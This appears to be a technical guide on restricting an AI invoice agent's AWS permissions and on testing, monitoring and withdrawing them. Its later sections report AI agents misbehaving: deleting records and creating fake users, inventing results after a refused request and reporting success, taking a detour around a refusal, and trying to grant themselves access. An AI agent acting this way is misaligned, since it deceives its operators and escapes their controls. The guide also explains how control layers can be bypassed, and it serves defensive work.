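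Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells access controls, told Help Net Security that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so companies plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The survey suggests that many companies would struggle to maintain four IAM policies, though it covered AI controls in general and doesn't show how many would manage it.

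Of the four policies, the session policy takes the most work because it needs an issuer, which someone has to maintain and protect. The company needs the role's policy anyway, can write the SCP once for all its agents, and has to change the boundary only when the agent's job changes.

The session policy is worth the effort for the invoice agent because its suppliers compete. It adds much less for an agent that uses the same data for every task. A boundary and an SCP are probably worth having for any agent that can change records or read confidential ones. To save effort, a team could generate the role's policy and the session policy from one file and write the boundary by hand, because it changes least often.

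### Requests that all four layers permit

IAM can't distinguish some harmful requests from normal work. `dynamodb:PutItem` creates a record, or replaces the existing one if the table already has a record with the same key. Suppose `inv-8841.pdf` has an older invoice's number printed on it, by mistake or on purpose. The agent writes the new amount under that number and overwrites the correct record. Every layer allows the request because the role, the table and the supplier are all the expected ones.

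In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) argues that people authorise a task while safeguards check individual operations, and that the harm often comes from the sequence of operations. The essay's main example is a Replit coding agent that, on the ninth day of an investor's use, deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake users. Huang relies on press accounts, which show that this kind of failure happens but not how often.

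An agent can also send data it is allowed to read to a destination it is allowed to use. Suppose suppliers can see their own records on a website. If the company didn't clear the model's context after a task for `supplier-117`, the agent could copy that supplier's prices into a record for `supplier-204`, whose staff could then read them. IAM wouldn't stop this, because it checks whether the agent is allowed to write to the record, not where the text came from. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

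A consumer product had a similar problem in September 2026. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer the reviewer's address. The reviewer had set the relevant permission to "Always" but believed Muse would still ask him about offers. Meta said the agent had not breached any privacy control.

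IAM never evaluates requests to services outside AWS. If the invoice agent has a key for the company's online accounting service, that service alone controls what the key permits. If the key allows paying any bill, the agent can pay any bill, and CloudTrail does not record the payments.

IAM can still limit how the agent gets such a credential. The boundary forbids access to every secret in Secrets Manager. Agents can also use `sts:GetWebIdentityToken`, which returns a signed token that proves the caller's AWS identity to an outside service (AWS News, 2025). The token lasts between 60 seconds and one hour. The SCP allows this action, but the invoice agent's other three policies omit it. ITmedia reports that the AWS IAM Credential Broker keeps the original credential and gives the agent's code only a short-lived token. An agent can still do harm with a short-lived token, but a stolen one soon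 stops working.

### Rules on individual tool calls

A rule that examines the contents of a request could catch some of these errors. AWS offers such rules in AgentCore Policy, which works with AgentCore Gateway, a service that connects agents to tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Policy intercepts each call through the gateway and checks it before the tool runs. Rules can refer to the user's identity and the values the agent sends to the tool.

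Teams write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or describe them in English and let the service draft the Cedar text. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar, like IAM, denies by default, and that one matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. For the invoice agent, a team could write:

```text
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"InvoiceTool__record_invoice",
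  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:gateway/invoice-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 10000 && context.input.replace == false
};
```

This rule permits the agent to record an invoice of up to 10,000 if it doesn't ask to replace an existing record. It would block the request if the model misread 1,249.00 as 124,900, but not if it misread the amount as 1,294. The condition on `replace` helps only if the tool's own code refuses to overwrite a record when that value is false.

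The rule also has no effect yet, because the agent writes to DynamoDB directly and those requests don't pass through the gateway. The company first has to move the write into a tool that sits behind the gateway and has its own role. It should then remove `dynamodb:PutItem` and `dynamodb:UpdateItem` from the policies of `agent-invoice`, including the boundary. IAM then blocks the agent's direct writes, and Cedar checks the writes it sends through the gateway.

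It is easy to write a rule that doesn't match the company's intention. In AWS's example, a user called John may process refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. That mistake is harmless, but the opposite mistake would allow a payment that the company meant to block.

One setting can also stop the whole layer from blocking requests. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two places to set the value `LOG_ONLY`. On a single rule, Policy records what that rule would have done while the other rules stay in force. On the link between the policy engine and the gateway, the gateway blocks nothing, regardless of the individual rules. If a team sets `LOG_ONLY` on the link when it meant to test one rule, or forgets to change the setting after a trial, this layer will log requests without blocking any.

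Cedar evaluates each request separately (InfoQ, 2026), so it can't enforce rules about a sequence of requests. Dogwood, a language that adds such rules, can require approval before an action, cap a running total or stop an agent from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data. The last kind of rule could help protect the supplier's prices, though it would also block some legitimate work. According to AWS, AgentCore's rules on sequences don't work across accounts or Regions, and they apply only if a token identifying the workload is passed through the whole chain of requests.

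The guarantees for AgentCore Policy are AWS's own claims. In an independent survey of many systems that check tool calls, Zhou and Zhang support the general method but find that it depends on a correct translation of the rule and on every relevant call reaching the monitor. They did not test AWS's products.

### What AWS Greenlight adds

AWS Greenlight, in preview since 1 December 2026, helps teams to write and check rules of this kind. As Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes it, the process has four steps:

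1. The team chooses which tools and network destinations the agent may use. Greenlight denies all others by default.
2. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to a set of rules, to find conflicts and ways around the intended limits. It also lists recorded calls that a proposed rule would have blocked.
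4. After the team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

Denying network destinations by default could help with credentials for outside services. If the sandbox can't connect to the accounting service, the agent can't use that service's key.

ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, said agents using Greenlight would never break their specified rules. AWS has long used the same proof technique to work out who can reach a resource under a set of IAM policies. A proof can cover every possible request, which testing cannot do. But it shows only that the rules as written have a certain property, so Greenlight would enforce a wrong rule if the language model misread a company procedure and nobody noticed.

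Garman also argued that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error (the exact figure is nearer 37%). This assumes that errors are unrelated and that none gets corrected. Even if both assumptions hold, Greenlight would prevent only errors that break a rule, so it wouldn't stop an agent from recording an invoice of 1,249 as 1,294.

The public accounts of Greenlight are based on AWS's description and customers' plans. Delta Air Lines, for example, plans to use it to check that agents follow airline policies, and LoanLogics, which makes mortgage auditing software, wants to check its agents against lenders' policies. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) also relays AWS's claims without an independent test.

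If a company already uses AgentCore Policy, Greenlight probably doesn't add a second independent layer. Both can enforce their rules at the same gateway, so a request that bypasses the gateway bypasses both. Strands Box enforces its rules at a separate point, so it might add more.

### Authorisation by the end user's identity

The user's identity can also limit what an agent does, as in AWS's example of an agent shared by sales and finance. Suppose finance lets its clerks ask the agent to correct invoices, and each clerk looks after certain suppliers. The service that holds the records could check the clerk's identity and refuse changes to invoices from another clerk's suppliers, even though the agent's role covers all suppliers. AWS describes the agent in this design as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper", according to Help Net Security.

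The service needs to know who the user is and which agent is acting. AWS announced a way to convey both in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). The agent exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that carries both identities and works for only one service. The user doesn't have to consent to each service separately, which is convenient but removes a chance to notice an unexpected request.

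This limit does little against mistakes within the user's own permissions. If a clerk may correct every record for `supplier-204`, her identity won't stop the agent from overwriting the wrong one. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner's article in Biometric Update, makes the related point that a sign-in shows who is asking but not what the agent may do for that person. In one of the author's tests, a user mentioned a deadline and an absent colleague, and the agent tried to grant the access itself instead of filing the access request it was supposed to file.

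The proposed remedy is to authorise one action at a time. Before the agent acts, the user sees the exact request and confirms it. The system then records the agent, the user, the resource and the single permitted action. It accepts a matching request once, and a different request needs a new confirmation. For the invoice agent, the clerk would confirm the invoice number, the old amount and the new one, which gives her a chance to notice that the number is wrong.

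Such a confirmation is useful only if the agent can't give it, so for riskier actions the author recommends a passkey or a biometric check. Asking for one on every invoice would probably lead clerks to approve without reading, so finance might require it only for replacing a record or for amounts above the limit in the Cedar rule.

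## Testing, introducing and changing the limits

Setting a boundary on a role that is already in use can stop a working agent, so a security team should find out beforehand what the boundary will refuse. For `agent-invoice`, the work could go in this order:

1. Find the agent roles that have no boundary.
2. Compare each role's past calls in CloudTrail with its draft boundary.
3. Test the draft in a separate AWS account.
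4. Set the boundary on the real role.
5. Watch for refused requests.
6. Tighten the boundary where it allows more than the job needs.

The command `get-role` shows a role's boundary, so a short script can check every role whose name begins with `agent-`:

```text
for role in $(aws iam list-roles --output text \
    --query "Roles[?starts_with(RoleName, 'agent-')].RoleName"); do
  aws iam get-role --role-name "$role" --output text \
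    --query "Role.[RoleName, PermissionsBoundary.PermissionsBoundaryArn]"
done
```

The script prints `None` beside each role without a boundary. It misses agent roles with other names, but the team can look for those roles by tag.

AWS's *Update permissions for a role* advises administrators to review a role's recent activity before changing its permissions. If CloudTrail shows a call that the draft boundary doesn't allow, someone who knows the job has to decide whether the job list is missing a task or the agent made a call it shouldn't have. CloudTrail records file reads and DynamoDB writes only if an administrator has turned on data events, so the team may have to turn them on and wait a few weeks to collect records.

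The test account needs the same SCPs as the real one, copies of the roles and some made-up invoices. When the team sets the boundary on the real role, someone from finance should be available to check for missing records. Allowing slightly too much at first makes an outage less likely, but the explicit denies should be in place from the first day, because no invoice task involves deleting files or changing IAM.

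### What each test can show

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with CloudTrail | Whether the draft would have refused past calls | Rare tasks and new kinds of call |
| IAM policy simulator | How the role's policies, boundary and SCPs would treat chosen requests | RCPs, session policies and some grants in resource-based policies |
| Access Analyzer's policy checks | Whether a policy allows anything it shouldn't | The combined effect of several policies |
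| Live test | What AWS decides in the actual set-up | Requests that nobody thought to try |

### Simulating requests

The IAM policy simulator works out whether AWS would allow a request without sending it. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* explains that it can include one boundary at a time and the account's SCPs. This command tests what would happen if someone attached a policy that allows everything to `agent-invoice` while the draft boundary was in force:

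```text
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-invoice \
  --policy-input-list "$(cat allow-everything.json)" \
  --permissions-boundary-policy-input-list "$(cat boundary.json)" \
  --action-names s3:GetObject s3:DeleteObject \
  --resource-arns arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/supplier-204/inv-8841.pdf \
  --context-entries file://context.json
```

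The result should be `allowed` for the read and `explicitDeny` for the deletion. The file `context.json` supplies values for the condition keys in the policies, such as the Region and the role's ARN. If a value is missing, the simulator returns an implicit deny. It lists the missing keys, except those that only an SCP uses, so forgetting a value for one of those can produce an implicit deny with no visible cause.

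In the IAM console, the team can exclude the boundary and run the same simulation again, as AWS's *How to simulate policies* describes. If the deletion is now allowed, the boundary was the only control that blocked it. The console doesn't let users set values for keys that only an SCP uses, and AWS's list of keys that the simulator fills in doesn't include `aws:PrincipalArn`, so the team should test `AgentServicesOnly` from the command line.

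Administrators can also test an SCP from the command line before attaching it. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, tried this with an SCP that denies requests outside the Tokyo Region. The simulator denied a file read in `us-east-1` and allowed it in Tokyo. As in a real organisation, the test needed an Allow statement at each level.

AWS does not list session policies among the policy types for the simulator. The team can work around this by running two simulations, one with the role's policy and one with the session policy in its place. If no resource-based policy grants access, AWS should allow a request only if both simulations allow it.

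AWS also states that the simulator doesn't support resource-based policies for roles. This restriction may not apply everywhere, since Akaike got separate decisions for a role and a bucket policy in a cross-account test from the command line. A grant made directly to an agent's session still needs a live test. Role chaining, which the credential issuer uses, also needs one because AWS warns that simulated results for it can differ from real ones.

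### Checking a policy with automated reasoning

Like Greenlight, Access Analyzer's custom policy checks use automated reasoning, so they aren't limited to requests that someone lists. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes two that suit the invoice agent.

CheckNoNewAccess compares an edited policy with an earlier one:

```text
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access \
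  --existing-policy-document file://agent-policy.json \
  --new-policy-document file://agent-policy-edited.json \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY
```

The check returns `FAIL` if an engineer has replaced `s3:GetObject` with `s3:*`. It also returns `FAIL` if the engineer has added the credit-notes bucket, because it detects wider access whether or not the agent needs it. AWS charges for each of these checks.

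To catch any role policy that goes beyond the boundary, a team can use as the earlier policy a reference policy with the boundary's actions and resources but no conditions. Using the boundary itself would cause false alarms. Even the invoice agent's original policy would fail, because it lacks the boundary's conditions on Region and tag. In AWS's own example, a policy fails because it omits a tag condition.

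CheckAccessNotGranted tests whether a policy allows any action on a list of sensitive ones:

```text
aws accessanalyzer check-access-not-granted \
  --policy-document file://boundary.json \
  --access '[{"actions": ["s3:DeleteObject", "iam:PutRolePolicy"]}]' \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY
```

The invoice agent's boundary should pass. It would also pass if someone removed the `DenyRiskyActions` statement, because the boundary would still not allow those actions. CheckNoNewAccess wouldn't detect the removal either. Without the statement, a bucket policy could let the agent's session delete invoices, so the team has to check separately that the explicit denies are still there.

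AWS's sample pipeline runs both checks whenever someone proposes a change to the code, and posts a comment if either fails. If a coding agent writes the changes, the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions should be stored where the agent can't edit them.

### Live tests that AWS should refuse

AWS recommends confirming simulated results in a live environment. A short script, rather than the agent, should send the test requests, because a model might not send them. The script should also send the three requests that the invoice task needs. Otherwise, a session in which every request fails would pass every test.

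All four policies refuse the agent's request to create a role, so that refusal doesn't prove that the boundary works. To test one layer, the team has to loosen the others in the test account:

| Request | Limits during the test | Layer that should refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the `supplier-117` folder | All in place | Session policy |
| Delete a made-up invoice | AdministratorAccess attached, no session policy | Boundary |
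| Read a test file that a bucket policy grants directly to the session | AdministratorAccess attached, no session policy | Boundary, through `DenyOtherData` |
| Stop a test CloudTrail trail | AdministratorAccess attached, no session policy or boundary | SCP |
| Remove the boundary from `agent-invoice`, using the role `invoice-deploy` | All in place | The pipeline's boundary or the SCP |

Each request acts on test data or a test role, so it does no harm if AWS unexpectedly allows it.

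### Reading an access-denied message

The error message usually shows which type of policy refused the request. If the invoice agent tries to read another supplier's file, the message should look like this:

```text
User: arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-invoice/inv-8841
is not authorized to perform: s3:GetObject
on resource: arn:aws:s3:::invoices-in/supplier-117/inv-3302.pdf
because no session policy allows the s3:GetObject action
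```

"Because no" indicates an implicit deny, and "with an explicit deny" indicates a Deny statement. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* gives the wording for each policy type, which would produce these endings for the invoice example:

| End of the message | What was attempted |
|---|---|
| `because no identity-based policy allows the dynamodb:UpdateItem action` | Correcting a record before the role's policy allows it |
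| `because no permissions boundary allows the kms:Decrypt action` | Opening an encrypted invoice when the boundary omits the key |
| `with an explicit deny in a permissions boundary` | Deleting an invoice |
| `with an explicit deny in a service control policy` | Turning off CloudTrail |
| `with an explicit deny in a resource control policy` | Reading a file in `payroll` |
| `because no role trust policy allows the sts:AssumeRole action` | Assuming `agent-invoice` without going through the issuer |

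Since early 2026, AWS has also been adding the denying policy's ARN to access denied messages, according to *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*. The ARN appears only if the policy is in the caller's account or organisation, and some services don't include it yet. Some services use a different message format.

When several policy types deny a request, the access-denied message shows only one of them. If the role's policy and the session policy both omit `dynamodb:UpdateItem`, and an engineer adds the permission only to the policy type shown in the message, the request will be denied again because of the other.

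AWS's steps for troubleshooting a denied request are to add the missing Allow statement or remove the Deny. That is the right fix when the policy is wrong, but an engineer or coding agent that did this after every denied request would remove the limits.

### How a refused agent behaves

People may not see the error message when a request is refused, because the agent receives it first and decides what to do next. *PALADIN* (2025), which concerns training agents to recover from failed tool calls, recommends that an agent refused for lack of permission stop and report the problem rather than retry. It advises waiting and retrying when a service is overloaded.

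Agents don't always stop when they are refused access. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on six coding tasks each in which a data service refused access. Qwen3-8B sent an average of 7.7 requests and Qwen3-32B sent 3.8. Qwen3-8B wrote a results file in two of its six runs and Qwen3-32B in three. Neither had the data, so they must have invented the contents. With the paper's recovery layer on, the agents sent one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

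Twelve runs with small models show that a refused request can lead to a false report of success, and that software around the model can change this. The invoice agent's code could end the task after an access-denied error and notify a person, without leaving the choice to the model. The runs don't show how often a larger model would invent results.

An agent may also look for another way to reach its goal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner fails, the agent might use a different scanner or upload the file unscanned. Likewise, if IAM denies the invoice agent access to a file, the agent might look for a copy through an email tool, which IAM may not control.

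| Behaviour | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | Many refusals of the same action in one session |
| A different route | A refusal followed by requests for similar data elsewhere |
| A false report of success | A finished task with no matching record in `Invoices` |

The team can search CloudTrail for refusals, which AWS re:Post also recommends for confirming that an SCP caused a refusal. For invoices, this again requires data events to be logged. Comparing new files with new records each day would catch an invoice that the agent falsely reported as processed.

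### When to widen a limit

The team should widen a limit only if the person responsible for the job, not just the agent, can name a task that needs the refused request. It should be a task that person would have put on the job list before the error.

| Refused request | What the team learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in a new bucket | Finance now keeps credit notes there | Allow reading from that bucket |
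| Correct a record | Finance wants the agent to make corrections | Add the action to the role's policy and the session policy, since the boundary already allows it |
| Read one old `supplier-117` invoice | `supplier-204` has bought that supplier | Issue a short session for this task |
| Read a password in Secrets Manager | An invoice contained the instruction | Change nothing and investigate the invoice |

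*AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system for agents that treats refusals as a normal part of operation. In one mode, the agent asks the user for permission. In another, called YOLO, a language model chooses new permissions and the agent retries until the request succeeds. The paper acknowledges that a malicious instruction could manipulate the model choosing the permissions.

People can produce the same result by approving every request. If `B` is what the boundary allows, each refusal then changes it to:

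```text
B_new = B ∪ {the refused request}
```

If the boundary were widened to allow each request it refused, it would end up allowing everything the agent had ever tried. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that such grants can add up to excess access "that no single review catches". For occasional tasks, AWS instead recommends temporary access that ends automatically when the operation finishes or the session expires.

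### Watching for missing and changed boundaries

detection.fyi's *AWS IAM Permissions Boundary Modified or Removed* documents an alert for two CloudTrail events that affect roles. `DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary` records the removal of a boundary, and `PutRolePermissionsBoundary` records a new or replacement one.

Someone can also widen a boundary by editing its policy, which produces neither event. The team should therefore watch for `CreatePolicyVersion` and `SetDefaultPolicyVersion` on every boundary policy. None of these alerts will detect a role that never had a boundary, so the team should also regularly run the script that lists such roles, perhaps every night.

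### Withdrawing an agent's access in an emergency

If the invoice agent starts overwriting correct records, the security team can replace its boundary with one that denies everything. AWS maintains a policy called AWSDenyAll, and AWS allows its own managed policies to serve as boundaries:

```text
aws iam put-role-permissions-boundary --role-name agent-invoice \
  --permissions-boundary arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AWSDenyAll
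```

The explicit deny also blocks grants made directly to the agent's session. This method leaves the role's own policies unchanged, so the team can restore access by setting the old boundary again.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how soon a new boundary affects open sessions. According to the console instructions in its guide to updating roles, the change takes effect only when someone next assumes the role. But *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that AWS evaluates a session's permissions at every request, and *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* adds that policy updates may take a few minutes to apply.

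The second explanation is more likely to be right, because it describes how AWS evaluates requests in general. The team should still plan for the slower case, in which the invoice agent's credentials would work for up to 15 more minutes and an agent with a twelve-hour session could continue for up to twelve hours. The team can measure the delay in its test account by changing the boundary during a session to block a harmless read, then repeating that read until AWS refuses it.

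When an administrator revokes a role's sessions, AWS attaches a policy called AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The policy denies everything to sessions that began before the revocation or within about 30 seconds after it.

| Method | Open sessions | Later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Set AWSDenyAll as the boundary | Blocked within minutes, or only when they end | Blocked |
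| Revoke sessions | Blocked once the policy takes effect | Allowed after about 30 seconds |
| Attach AWSDenyAll as an ordinary policy | Blocked, usually within minutes | Blocked |

Revocation alone wouldn't stop the invoice agent, because the issuer starts a new session for the next invoice. A sound order is:

1. Stop the issuer and the `invoice-deploy` pipeline.
2. Set AWSDenyAll as the boundary.
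3. Revoke the open sessions.
4. Send a harmless request under the role and confirm that AWS refuses it.

The pipeline has to stop because its permissions let it set `agent-invoice-boundary` again, which would undo the withdrawal. The team must use the `security-admin` role for the second and third steps, because the company's SCP blocks everyone else from using a boundary outside the approved pattern. The team should also cancel any keys the agent holds for outside services.

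If only one task has gone wrong, the team can use a policy to deny that session alone by checking the condition key `aws:userid`, which includes the session name. For example, the team could block `inv-8841` while the agent continues with other invoices.

### Maturity levels and a reviewer's checklist

AWS describes five levels of maturity for managing agents' permissions. These are the features closest to the invoice example:

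| Level | Typical features |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Shared keys, broad permissions, no boundaries and no regular reviews |
| 2. Emerging | A separate role for each agent and a first attempt at narrow policies |
| 3. Defined | SCPs, short sessions with session policies, and findings from Access Analyzer |
| 4. Proactive | A boundary on every agent role, temporary extra access, and prompt alerts about policy changes |
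| 5. Optimised | Continuous checks, automated corrections, documented reviews and simulated attacks |

A team doesn't need to reach level 3 before it sets boundaries, because a boundary takes only one policy and one command. AWS's guidance lists missing boundaries as a common mistake. The levels describe only which controls exist, so even a weak boundary, such as one that allows `s3:*` on every bucket, could count towards level 4.

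AWS recommends using Access Analyzer every quarter to look for unused and excessive permissions, with an automated review of findings every week. *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* adds that the frequency of reviews should match each agent's risk. An agent that changes payment records should have at least the quarterly review, plus new tests whenever its model or tools change.

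At each review, the reviewer should ask for evidence of the following, then record the findings, the date and who approved them:

| What to check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every agent role has a boundary. | A list of all agent roles and their boundaries, including roles with unusual names |
| The boundary matches the job. | A current job list, with a reason for each permission the agent hasn't used |
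| The role's own policies are narrow. | The attached policies, with no leftover AdministratorAccess |
| The explicit denies still work. | A refused live request that a bucket policy would otherwise have allowed |
| Agents and pipelines can't change their own limits. | A list of roles that can edit boundaries, and refused attempts by the pipeline |
| The SCPs apply to the account. | The SCPs attached at each level, and the trust policy of any exempt role |
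| Each task has its own session policy. | The role's trust policy, the issuer's code and a sample of sessions |
| Each widened limit has a reason. | The task and the person who approved it, for every change since the last review |
| Alerts reach someone. | The response to a test change |
| Emergency withdrawal works. | The date of the last drill and the time until AWS refused a request |
| Tests are up to date. | Results dated after the latest change to the model, tools or policies |
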